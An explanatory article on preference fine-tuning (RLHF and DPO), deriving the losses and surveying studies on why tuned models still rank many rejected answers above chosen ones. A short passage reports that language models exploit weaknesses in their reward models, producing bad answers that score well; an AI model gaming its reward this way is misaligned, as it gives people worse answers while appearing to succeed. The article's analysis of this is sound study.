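# Preferences that alignment fine-tuning fails to learn, and how to measure them

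## What is preference fine-tuning meant to teach a model?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After pretraining, it can produce many different answers to the same question, some of them bad. In preference fine-tuning, developers take pairs of answers, mark the better one in each, and adjust the model to favour answers like those.

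The adjustment is often incomplete, and a tuned model may still favour the worse answer in some of the pairs it was trained on. An *unlearned preference* is one that is present in the data but that the tuned model does not show under some stated test. A little mathematics shows exactly what the training rewards, which helps explain how unlearned preferences can arise.

### Preference pairs and their labels

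A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For example, the prompt might ask whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A labeler might choose "No, it is far too narrow to see from that distance" over "Yes, it is the only human structure visible from there." In its basic form, the pair doesn't record why the labeler chose that answer or how much better it is.

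If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data probably includes both answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar case to explain the purpose of the tuning. If half of all people hold a misconception, developers want the model to learn about it but not to assert it in half of its replies. The tuning is meant to select among things the model can already do. Developers could instead write good answers and train the model to imitate them, but comparisons are often easier to collect, and open-ended writing rarely has one best answer to imitate. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives that second reason in its account of a small chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili.

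Test results fit this account fairly well. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on each of 14 preference datasets. The best versions gained more than 8 points in truthfulness and in instruction following, while factual knowledge scores hardly changed. In Li and colleagues' own model, open-ended answers likewise improved while knowledge and reasoning stayed essentially unchanged.

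People or language models can choose the better answer in each pair, or the label can come from votes on web forums, where a comment with many upvotes is ranked above one with few. The datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared include all three kinds of label and range from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. About 40 mostly English-speaking labelers supplied the labels for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the method famous, according to Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls human labels "a key bottleneck", and models now do much of the labeling. For one batch of 125,000 pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3, GPT-4.1 picked a winning and a losing model from a pool of 23, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

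Li and colleagues used different methods for different tasks. For writing tasks, a reward model (a network that grades answers) scored samples. For instruction following, people built the pairs. For unsafe requests, the team first used human-written refusals as the chosen answers, but these were so unlike the model's own prose that training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other things. The team then replaced them with refusals they prompted the model to write.

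Labels are also noisy. Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries. Two people agreed 87% of the time when one summary came from a clearly worse system, but only 65% of the time when both came from good systems. A model that matched every label would match many that a second labeler would have reversed.

### The probability of a whole answer

To ask which of two answers a model favours, one needs a number for each. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these along the way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the general rule. Written out for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

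$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its parameters $\theta$, and $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on are the tokens of the answer in order.

Each factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of one half, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of about one in a million, and an answer of 200 tokens about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Numbers that small are awkward to compute with. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and preserves the order of the answers. The log-probabilities here are about −13.9 and −138.6, and the one closer to zero belongs to the more probable answer.

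Length still strongly affects the sum. A long, careful answer can have a far lower total than a short, wrong one, even if none of its words is surprising. The standard preference objectives use the plain sum, but some other training objectives correct for length. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports switching partway through an earlier training stage to a loss that averages within each conversation, because long outputs were dominating the total.

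### From comparisons to scores

Training also needs a rule that connects a bare choice between two answers to a quantity the computer can optimize. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and the chance that a labeler prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

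where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. The formula also assumes that one score per answer can explain every labeler's choices, which is doubtful when labelers want different things.

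### RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this model in three steps, which Rafailov and colleagues set out as follows.

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* Developers train the pretrained model on good example answers, so that it produces replies of the right general shape. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already turns up now and then. *What Broke & Why* (2026) has the case of a search agent whose queries were all malformed, so that every attempt failed alike and the reward stayed flat until a few hundred well-formed examples got it going.

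2. *Reward modelling.* The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers and labelers choose between them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to give the chosen answer $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_l$. The loss for one pair is
$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big).$$
It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

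3. *Reinforcement learning.* The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The objective is
$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term of that objective penalizes the tuned model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the tuned model has moved. It is the average, over answers the tuned model writes, of the log of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. Beta sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger beta keeps the tuned model closer to the reference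 model, even when moving further would increase reward.

Developers accept the restraint because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. When its answers move far from that data, the language model can find bad ones that score well. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that larger language models exploit the weaknesses of their reward models more, especially when the reward model is smaller than the language model. In response, NVIDIA built a bigger reward model, itself a language model that reads two answers side by side before scoring them.

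### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, raise it if the reward is high, and rescale so that everything sums to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

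$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is the *implicit reward*: beta times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and under the reference model. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss,

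$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big],$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. Developers can minimize this loss directly on a fixed file of preference pairs.

At the first step, the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is 0.69, the value for a coin toss. Li and colleagues set beta to 0.1, so for the chosen answer's implicit reward to lead by 1, the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities must move by 10 in its favour. That shifts the odds between the answers by a factor of about 22,000, but over a 200-token answer it requires only roughly 5% more probability per token.

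The loss also gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong. It scales each pair's update by $\sigma$ of the rejected answer's lead in implicit reward, so a pair has a weight of 0.95 if the rejected answer leads by 3 and 0.05 if it trails by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In theory, then, the model should first correct the pairs it ranks in the wrong order, which makes it more surprising that many stay in that order.

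DPO takes less compute than PPO because the model does not have to generate new answers during training. In early comparisons of quality, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO as good as PPO or better, while Ivison and colleagues, using the same preference data for both methods, found PPO better by an average of 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. Many variants followed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists several, including SimPO, which drops the reference model, and KTO, which needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer.

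### How developers check the result

The model trains on pairs called the training set. Developers set aside other pairs, the held-out set, to check whether the model has learned something general or only memorized its examples.

Both sets test the model on answers that already exist. A win rate measures how often a judge prefers the tuned model's own answer to one from another source. In the summarization test of Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 served as judge and preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Win rates also depend a good deal on the judge. In direct comparisons between the two methods, people preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned concision and only 47% when they did not, because it favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

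### Where preference training stands in 2026

In 2026 preference training is usually one of several stages. Much of the effort has gone to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are both trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes reasoning models for which Mistral puts preference training last, after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Mistral uses an online form of DPO in which the current model writes two answers and a reward model ranks them. Nemotron 3 Super's behavioural training also ends with a separate RLHF stage. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into one, using RLHF mainly in the chat specialist. Developers often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning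 and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why*. It seems to be used mostly where no program can check the answer, as with tone, helpfulness and conversational manner. Apart from *What Broke & Why*, these examples all come from open models, and closed models may be trained differently.

### The assumption behind the loss

Developers use the loss to guide preference fine-tuning, assuming that a lower loss means the model has learned the preferences. For example, *MINT* (2026) used DPO to tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,956 preference pairs from emotional-support conversations, and kept the version with the lowest loss on 224 held-out pairs. That loss fell from 0.69 to 0.34. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from near chance and levelled off at about 0.84, so the model still ranked about 36 of the 224 pairs in the wrong order.

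The two figures are compatible because the loss is an average. Suppose there are only two pairs, both starting at a loss of 0.69. On the first, the chosen answer's lead grows to 4 and the loss drops to 0.02. On the second, the chosen answer falls behind by 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.97. The average loss has improved to 0.50, even though the model has got worse on one of the two pairs. The DPO loss also measures only change relative to the reference model, so the rejected answer may still be more probable than the chosen one even on the pair that improved. Whether that preference then counts as learned depends on the test used.

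## When does a preference count as unlearned?

In a made-up pair, the chosen answer is 60 tokens long and the rejected answer is 40. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −60 and −50, so it favours the rejected answer. After DPO with a beta of 0.1, the tuned model gives them −57 and −53.

The implicit reward, beta times the change in log-probability, is 0.3 for the chosen answer and −0.3 for the rejected one. This margin of 0.6 lowers the loss on the pair from 0.69 to 0.44, so the model has learned the preference by DPO's training objective. Yet the rejected answer is still about 55 ($e^4$) times as probable as the chosen one, so anyone who compares only the two probabilities will call the preference unlearned. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length puts the chosen answer ahead again, at −0.95 per token against −1.33.

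| Test | Before tuning | After tuning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ranking | rejected answer 22,000 times as probable | rejected answer 55 times as probable | unlearned |
| Ranking per token | −1.00 against −1.25 | −0.95 against −1.33 | learned |
| Implicit reward lead above zero | 0 | 0.6 | learned |
| Implicit reward lead above a margin of 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | learned |
| What the model writes when asked | unknown | unknown | needs fresh answers and a judge |

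Per token, the reference model already favoured the chosen answer, so on that measure training had nothing to fix.

### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Let the *gap* be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's. In the example it goes from −10 to −4. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, count a pair as correctly ranked if

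$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x),$$

which means a gap of zero or more. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. For a DPO model, reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. Beta cancels from both sides of that comparison, leaving

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} > \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

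The gap only has to beat the reference model's gap, and −4 beats −10.

The tests can also disagree in the other direction. If the gap falls from +20 to +15, the chosen answer is still about 3 million times as probable as the rejected one, but the pair fails the reward test because the chosen answer's implicit reward is 0.5 lower than the rejected answer's. In RLHF, reward accuracy usually refers to the separate reward model, which can score a pair correctly while the language model tuned on its scores still ranks the pair wrongly.

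Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users get answers sampled from the tuned model, not from its ratio to the reference model. Reward accuracy has the advantage of matching what DPO trains, and it also removes some influences unrelated to quality. For example, an answer full of rare names has a low probability under both models. Most of that effect cancels in the ratio, but it counts against the answer in a raw ranking.

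Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model's gap on a pair is $-c$, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the example, $c = 10$ and beta is 0.1, so the loss must fall to 0.31 to pass the ranking test, but it has only reached 0.44. If $c$ were 30, with the same beta, the loss would have to fall to 0.05.

A pair can fail the ranking test even after perfect optimization, because the RLHF objective also rewards staying close to the reference model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers under the model that maximizes this objective. That gap equals the reference model's gap plus the difference in true reward divided by beta. If the reference model's gap is −10 and beta is 0.1, the reward difference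 must exceed 1 for the chosen answer to end up more probable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that means more than 73% of labelers must prefer the chosen answer. If only 70% do, the optimal model still makes the rejected answer about 4.6 times as probable.

The example falls in what Yang and colleagues call the "undesirable solution space", where a model's gap has improved on the reference gap but not yet reached zero. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1, they estimate that the RLHF optimum would leave the rejected answer at least as probable in 45.5% of pairs. That estimate depends on very small reward differences, averaging about 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that people pick the better answer only 50.5% of the time. Larger differences would lower the share, though perhaps not by much, since the correction of 10 that the example needs is small compared with the reference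 gaps' standard deviation of about 47.

They also followed pairs through DPO training, using reference models they had deliberately made worse by training on rejected answers. No pair was in the region at the start, when the tuned and reference models were identical. The share of pairs in the region then rose as the model improved relative to the reference, and fell as some pairs crossed zero. Many pairs stayed just short of zero.

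### Correcting for length

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) argues for using the average log-probability per token to remove the effect of length. This average is also closer to the quantity that guides generation, and programs commonly use it to rank candidate texts or multiple-choice options.

Measurements by Meng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement in the worked pair is common. They trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. In almost half of the training pairs whose implicit rewards were in the right order, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability. The length correction also matters in the training objective. When they removed it from their own method, the model learned poorly on pairs whose chosen answer was shorter, and it produced long, repetitive text. In one setting, its length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval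 2 benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

Chen and colleagues are more doubtful about testing with length-normalized ranking, because it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalized probability. A model's chance of producing a text is still the full product of the text's token probabilities. They report ranking accuracy with and without normalization anyway, and normalizing raises it by 11 to 14 points for the four tuned models they examined most closely.

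The average is also biased, because padding can raise it. Suppose the rejected answer in the example gained 40 very predictable tokens at −0.1 each. Its total would fall from −53 to −57, but its average would rise from −1.33 to −0.71, above the chosen answer's −0.95. The per-token test is a reasonable check on whether length alone explains a ranking failure, but it seems a poor choice as the only test.

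### How large a lead is enough?

A lead of 0.001 in implicit reward could easily be noise, so some researchers require a minimum lead. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as learned once the chosen answer's lead rises above 0.4 and stays there for the rest of training. A lead of 0.4 corresponds to a predicted 60% chance that a labeler would pick the chosen answer.

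Two papers that use the same threshold with different betas are applying different tests, because beta determines how much the gap must grow to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues set beta to 0.01, so the gap has to grow by 40 to produce a lead of 0.4. At a beta of 0.1, it has to grow by only 4. The gap in the worked pair grows by 6, which passes at a beta of 0.1 but fails at 0.01, where the lead would be only 0.06.

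A bigger lead isn't always better. If 55% of labelers prefer the chosen answer, the correct lead under Bradley-Terry is 0.2, so a model that matched that split exactly would fail the 0.4 test. When Meng and colleagues trained models to reach increasingly large margins, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate of the models' own answers rose and then fell.

### Contextual preference accuracy

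Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a version of the reward test that allows for disagreement among labelers. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a labeler prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, and let $f$ be the implicit reward of $y$ minus that of $y'$. Contextual preference accuracy is

$$P(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta\,\mathbf{1}\{f>0\} + (1-\eta)\,\mathbf{1}\{f<0\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{f=0\}\Big],$$

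where each indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over prompts and pairs of answers.

The measure depends on whether tuning has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. In the worked pair, the ratio of the two probabilities rose from about 1/22,000 to 1/55. If 70% of labelers prefer the chosen answer, the tuned model scores 0.7 on the pair, which is the best possible score. A model whose ratio had fallen would score 0.3. The reference model ties with itself on every pair and scores 0.5, which provides a baseline that raw ranking lacks. With one label per pair, the measure reduces to ordinary reward accuracy with half credit for ties.

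Its main attraction is a guarantee. Wills and colleagues adapt a standard result about logistic loss to show that

$$P^* - P(f) \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^*},$$

where $P^*$ is the best achievable accuracy, $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is the model's expected loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach. A model whose loss is within 0.005 of the minimum is therefore within 10 points of the best accuracy. Raw ranking has no comparable guarantee, because the loss a pair needs depends on how wrong the reference model was. The practical difficulty is that nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$ for a real dataset with one label per pair.

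Wills and colleagues caution that even when the score is high, the rejected answer may still be more probable than the preferred one. Both answers may also have become less probable, with the lost probability going to other text. A high score alone also doesn't establish that the model now writes better answers.

### What the model writes

In the worked example, the tuned model would produce the exact text of the more probable answer about once in $10^{23}$ attempts, so which of the two answers is more probable has almost no direct effect on users. Users notice the kind of answer the model writes, which win rates test more directly.

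A model's accuracy on preference pairs can be almost unrelated to the quality of the answers it writes. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compares models trained offline, on a fixed set of pairs, with models trained online, which wrote new answers during training for a preference model to compare. A larger preference model stood in for human judgment throughout. On the fixed pairs, the offline models reached 60–70% accuracy by a reference-relative test like DPO's reward accuracy, while the online models stayed just below 50%. But the online models wrote better answers. Among the offline models, too, accuracy on pairs had little correlation with win rate.

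The online models appeared to learn nothing from the pairs on the reward test, probably because they never had a fixed set to learn. As soon as an online model improves, it writes different answers, so the comparisons change too. Training still makes better answers more probable, but testing on the original pairs doesn't show this.

A model trained offline can have the opposite problem and rank pairs of responses well without writing any better. It has then learned the preference but doesn't express it in its writing. In a single DPO run on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was still close to its reference, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Ranking accuracy is probably most informative about writing early in training, before the model has moved far from its reference.

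If a judge prefers the tuned model's answers 55% of the time, that win rate doesn't show which preferences in the data the model failed to learn. A more direct test for a single trait, such as politeness, is to check whether tuning shifts the model's behaviour in the direction the data favour.

A trait can pass that test even when the model gets many individual pairs wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two OpenAssistant reward models. Both were trained on other preference data, but only one was also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. With other labelled features held constant, the estimated effect of harmlessness on the reward was −0.85 in the model without Anthropic's pairs and +2.09 in the model with them, a clear shift in the intended direction. The model trained on Anthropic's pairs still scored the rejected answer higher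 in 26% of them.

### Comparing the model before and after training

That 26%, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance, combines two kinds of failure. Each pair has four possible outcomes when checked under both models. Revel and colleagues report the shares of pairs that stayed right and pairs that reversed, and the other two shares can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
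|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | stayed right: about 48% | reversed: about 8% |
| **Wrong before training** | corrected: about 26% | stayed wrong: about 18% |

Training failed to fix the pairs that stayed wrong, but it did damage in the reversed pairs, and more of the same training might do more. Overall accuracy hides these reversals. It rose from 57% to 74%, even though the later model got wrong about one in seven of the pairs that the earlier model had right.

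Which group a pair falls into also depends on the test. Raw ranking places the worked pair among those that stayed wrong, while ranking per token places it among those that stayed right. Implicit rewards can't sort pairs into the four groups, because they are all zero before training.

The term "unlearning" can mislead anyone searching this literature. Chen and colleagues write that a model "unlearns" a correct ranking when the pair reverses. Elsewhere, the term often means deliberately removing knowledge from a model.

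### Wrong labels and later losses

Sometimes a reward model keeps disagreeing with a pair's label because the label is wrong. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model kept matching that label, but on only 34% of those where the reward model kept disagreeing with it. Many of the apparent failures may therefore be labeling errors. But the two models may also agree because they share a bias that people don't have.

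Gao and colleagues tested the wrong-label explanation more directly. They ranked the pairs in a small, carefully selected dataset by difficulty, using the loss of models that had not trained on them, and flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. Flipping should have helped if most of those labels were wrong, but it didn't relieve the drop in performance that came from training on hard pairs. This is evidence against the idea that hard pairs are mostly mislabelled, but a sizable minority could be. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, flipping all of them would have made three correct labels wrong for every wrong one it fixed. The datasets also differ, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Fresh labels from several people would help distinguish wrong labels from unlearned preferences.

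A model can also learn a preference during tuning and then lose it. Comparing the first and last versions can't detect this, because a pair that goes from wrong to right and back to wrong looks the same as one that stayed wrong. Gao and colleagues use a stricter rule that requires the lead to hold at every later step, but it too shows only that the preference didn't last. The problem is worse when another training stage follows DPO, as in OLMo 3. If the finished model fails on a pair, either stage could be the cause, and developers need to test the version saved between them to find out which.

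## How often do tuned models still give the rejected answer the higher probability?

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how 14 open models ranked the answers in six preference datasets. On three datasets with two answers per prompt, the four preference-tuned models gave the chosen answer the higher probability in only 23% to 47% of pairs. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised the range to 43% to 56%, close to chance.

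### The 2024 survey

Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset, using the held-out part where there was one, and computed the full probability of every answer. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four tuned models. Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tülu-2-DPO-7B were trained with DPO, and Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat with RLHF.

| Dataset | Source of the preference | Raw | Per token |
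|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | crowdworkers | 46.1–46.7% | 50.9–52.5% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit votes | 23.1–24.2% | 42.5–45.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | four human raters per pair | 39.1–42.1% | 53.4–55.6% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | synthetic pairs | 75.4–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% |
| StackExchange (full order) | upvotes and accepted answers | 12.8–22.3% | 32.1–33.0% |
| UltraFeedback (full order) | GPT-4 | 1.2–1.8% | 2.5–3.5% |

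The last two rows use a harder test, because those datasets can have more than two answers per prompt and a model passes only if it ranks all of them correctly. With UltraFeedback's four answers, random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time (1 in 24), and the models did slightly worse.

Synthetic Instruct GPT-J is the only dataset with high scores, and its pairs seem easy even without preference tuning. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, ranked 66% of them correctly by raw probability and 82% by probability per token.

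For Zephyr and Tülu 2, the survey also includes the versions from before DPO. Raw accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points on any dataset, sometimes up and sometimes down. Sampling error on 1,000 pairs is about ±3 points, so the survey detects no effect of DPO on these rankings. But this is partly a test of whether tuning carries over to new data, because many developers don't document which preference datasets they used. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen answers alone. Accuracy hardly moved, which didn't surprise them because such training gives a model no information about how the two answers compare.

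Length accounts for much of the shortfall in the raw scores. Figures in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) imply that the preferred answer is the longer one in about 61% of HH-RLHF pairs and 67% of Stanford pairs. Raw ranking favours shorter answers, and always picking the shorter one would score about 39% on HH-RLHF and 33% on Stanford. Length can therefore explain why a model's raw score falls below 50%, but it doesn't explain well why per-token scores, which remove most of the bias against longer answers, also stay close to 50%.

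### How well could perfect training do?

Even perfect training would leave some pairs wrongly ranked, so Chen and colleagues calculate an *idealized ranking accuracy*, the accuracy a model would have if training perfectly optimized its objective on people's true preferences.

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen answer. Let $g$ be the tuned model's gap on the pair and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's. Averaged over all the raters' votes, the DPO loss on the pair is

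$$-\alpha \log \sigma\big(\beta(g - g_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(-\beta(g - g_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

It is lowest when the model's predicted share of votes equals the true share, so that $\sigma(\beta(g^* - g_{\mathrm{ref}})) = \alpha$. Solving for the optimal gap $g^*$ gives

$$g^* = g_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

This matches the RLHF optimum given earlier, because under the Bradley-Terry model the difference in reward between the two answers is $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. Idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with $g^*$ above zero.

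The worked pair from the previous section has a reference gap of −10. With a beta of 0.1, an 80% preference adds 13.9 and brings the gap to +3.9, so the ideal model makes the chosen answer about 48 times as probable as the rejected one. A 70% preference adds only 8.5, which leaves the gap at −1.5 and the rejected answer ahead. A larger beta makes correction harder, since at a beta of 1 even an 80% preference adds 1.4.

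The *alignment gap* is the difference between this ideal and a model's actual accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured it on AlpacaFarm, because the formula needs several votes per pair and most datasets publish only one label. They didn't know every model's beta, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The ideal figures below are the medians.

| Model | Raw accuracy | Raw ideal | Gap | Per-token accuracy | Per-token ideal | Gap |
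|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 57 | 54% | 98% | 44 |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 57 | 53% | 97% | 44 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 53 | 54% | 73% | 19 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 59 | 53% | 97% | 44 |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 points, but the ideal figures may be too high. AlpacaFarm has only four votes per pair. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the opposing share at 0.001, as if 99.9% of people preferred the chosen answer. But if only 80% of people prefer an answer, four raters will still all choose it 41% of the time. For the pair in the worked example, using 99.9% instead of 80% would raise the correction from 13.9 to 69.

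The raw ideal figures are also hard to reproduce from the formula. At a beta of 10, even a unanimous vote moves the gap by only 0.7. Before DPO, Tülu 2 ranked about 42% of these pairs correctly, but its lowest reported ideal accuracy at any beta is 91%. For both numbers to be right, about half of the pairs would need a reference gap between −0.7 and zero, but gaps between whole answers are usually much wider.

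The estimate by Yang and colleagues for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, described earlier, implies a far lower ceiling of 54.5%. It uses reward differences that average about 0.02, while a unanimous AlpacaFarm vote counts as a difference of 6.9. With the lower ceiling, a model that ranked 54% of the pairs correctly would have almost no alignment gap. The survey is good evidence that tuned models rank many pairs wrongly. How many of those pairs perfect training would fix depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to the other, and four votes are too few to measure that.

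The derivation also assumes that the model can adjust every gap freely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy case where it can't. The model has one adjustable number and chooses among three answers, so it can't change their probabilities independently. It starts by giving each answer a probability of one third. DPO changes these to 47%, 21% and 32%, which puts the answers in the wrong order and lowers the average reward. When each pair of answers is compared equally often, DPO raises the average reward instead. Real models have billions of parameters, but many prompts share them, so a milder version of this conflict seems possible.

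### The loss needed to correct a ranking

When the reference model's gap on a pair is $-c$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(g + c))$, where $g$ is the tuned model's gap. The ranking is correct only when $g$ is positive, so the loss must fall below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, the threshold given in the previous section. For the worked pair, the threshold is 0.313 and training lowered the loss only to 0.437, so the tuned model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

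The threshold falls quickly as $c$, the reference model's error, grows. In the table, which uses a beta of 0.1, the third column gives the share of raters who must prefer the chosen answer for even perfect optimization to correct the pair. The last column gives the weight that DPO still puts on the pair when the two answers become equally probable.

| Reference error $c$ | Loss needed | Raters needed | Weight left |
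|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 52% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

An error of 50 isn't exotic, given how widely the reference gaps that Yang and colleagues measured are spread.

DPO's weights help to explain why it leaves so many rankings wrong, even though they are largest for the pairs it gets most wrong. DPO measures error by implicit reward, which starts at zero, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, however well or badly the reference model ranked it. The weight shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. On a pair with a large reference error, the weight is almost zero before the ranking changes. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction" and proposes a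 modified loss, Hybrid-DPO, to prevent it.

A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly stays correctly ranked as long as its loss remains below the starting value. Training can therefore lower the average loss a long way by widening the preferred answer's lead on these pairs, without correcting any wrong rankings.

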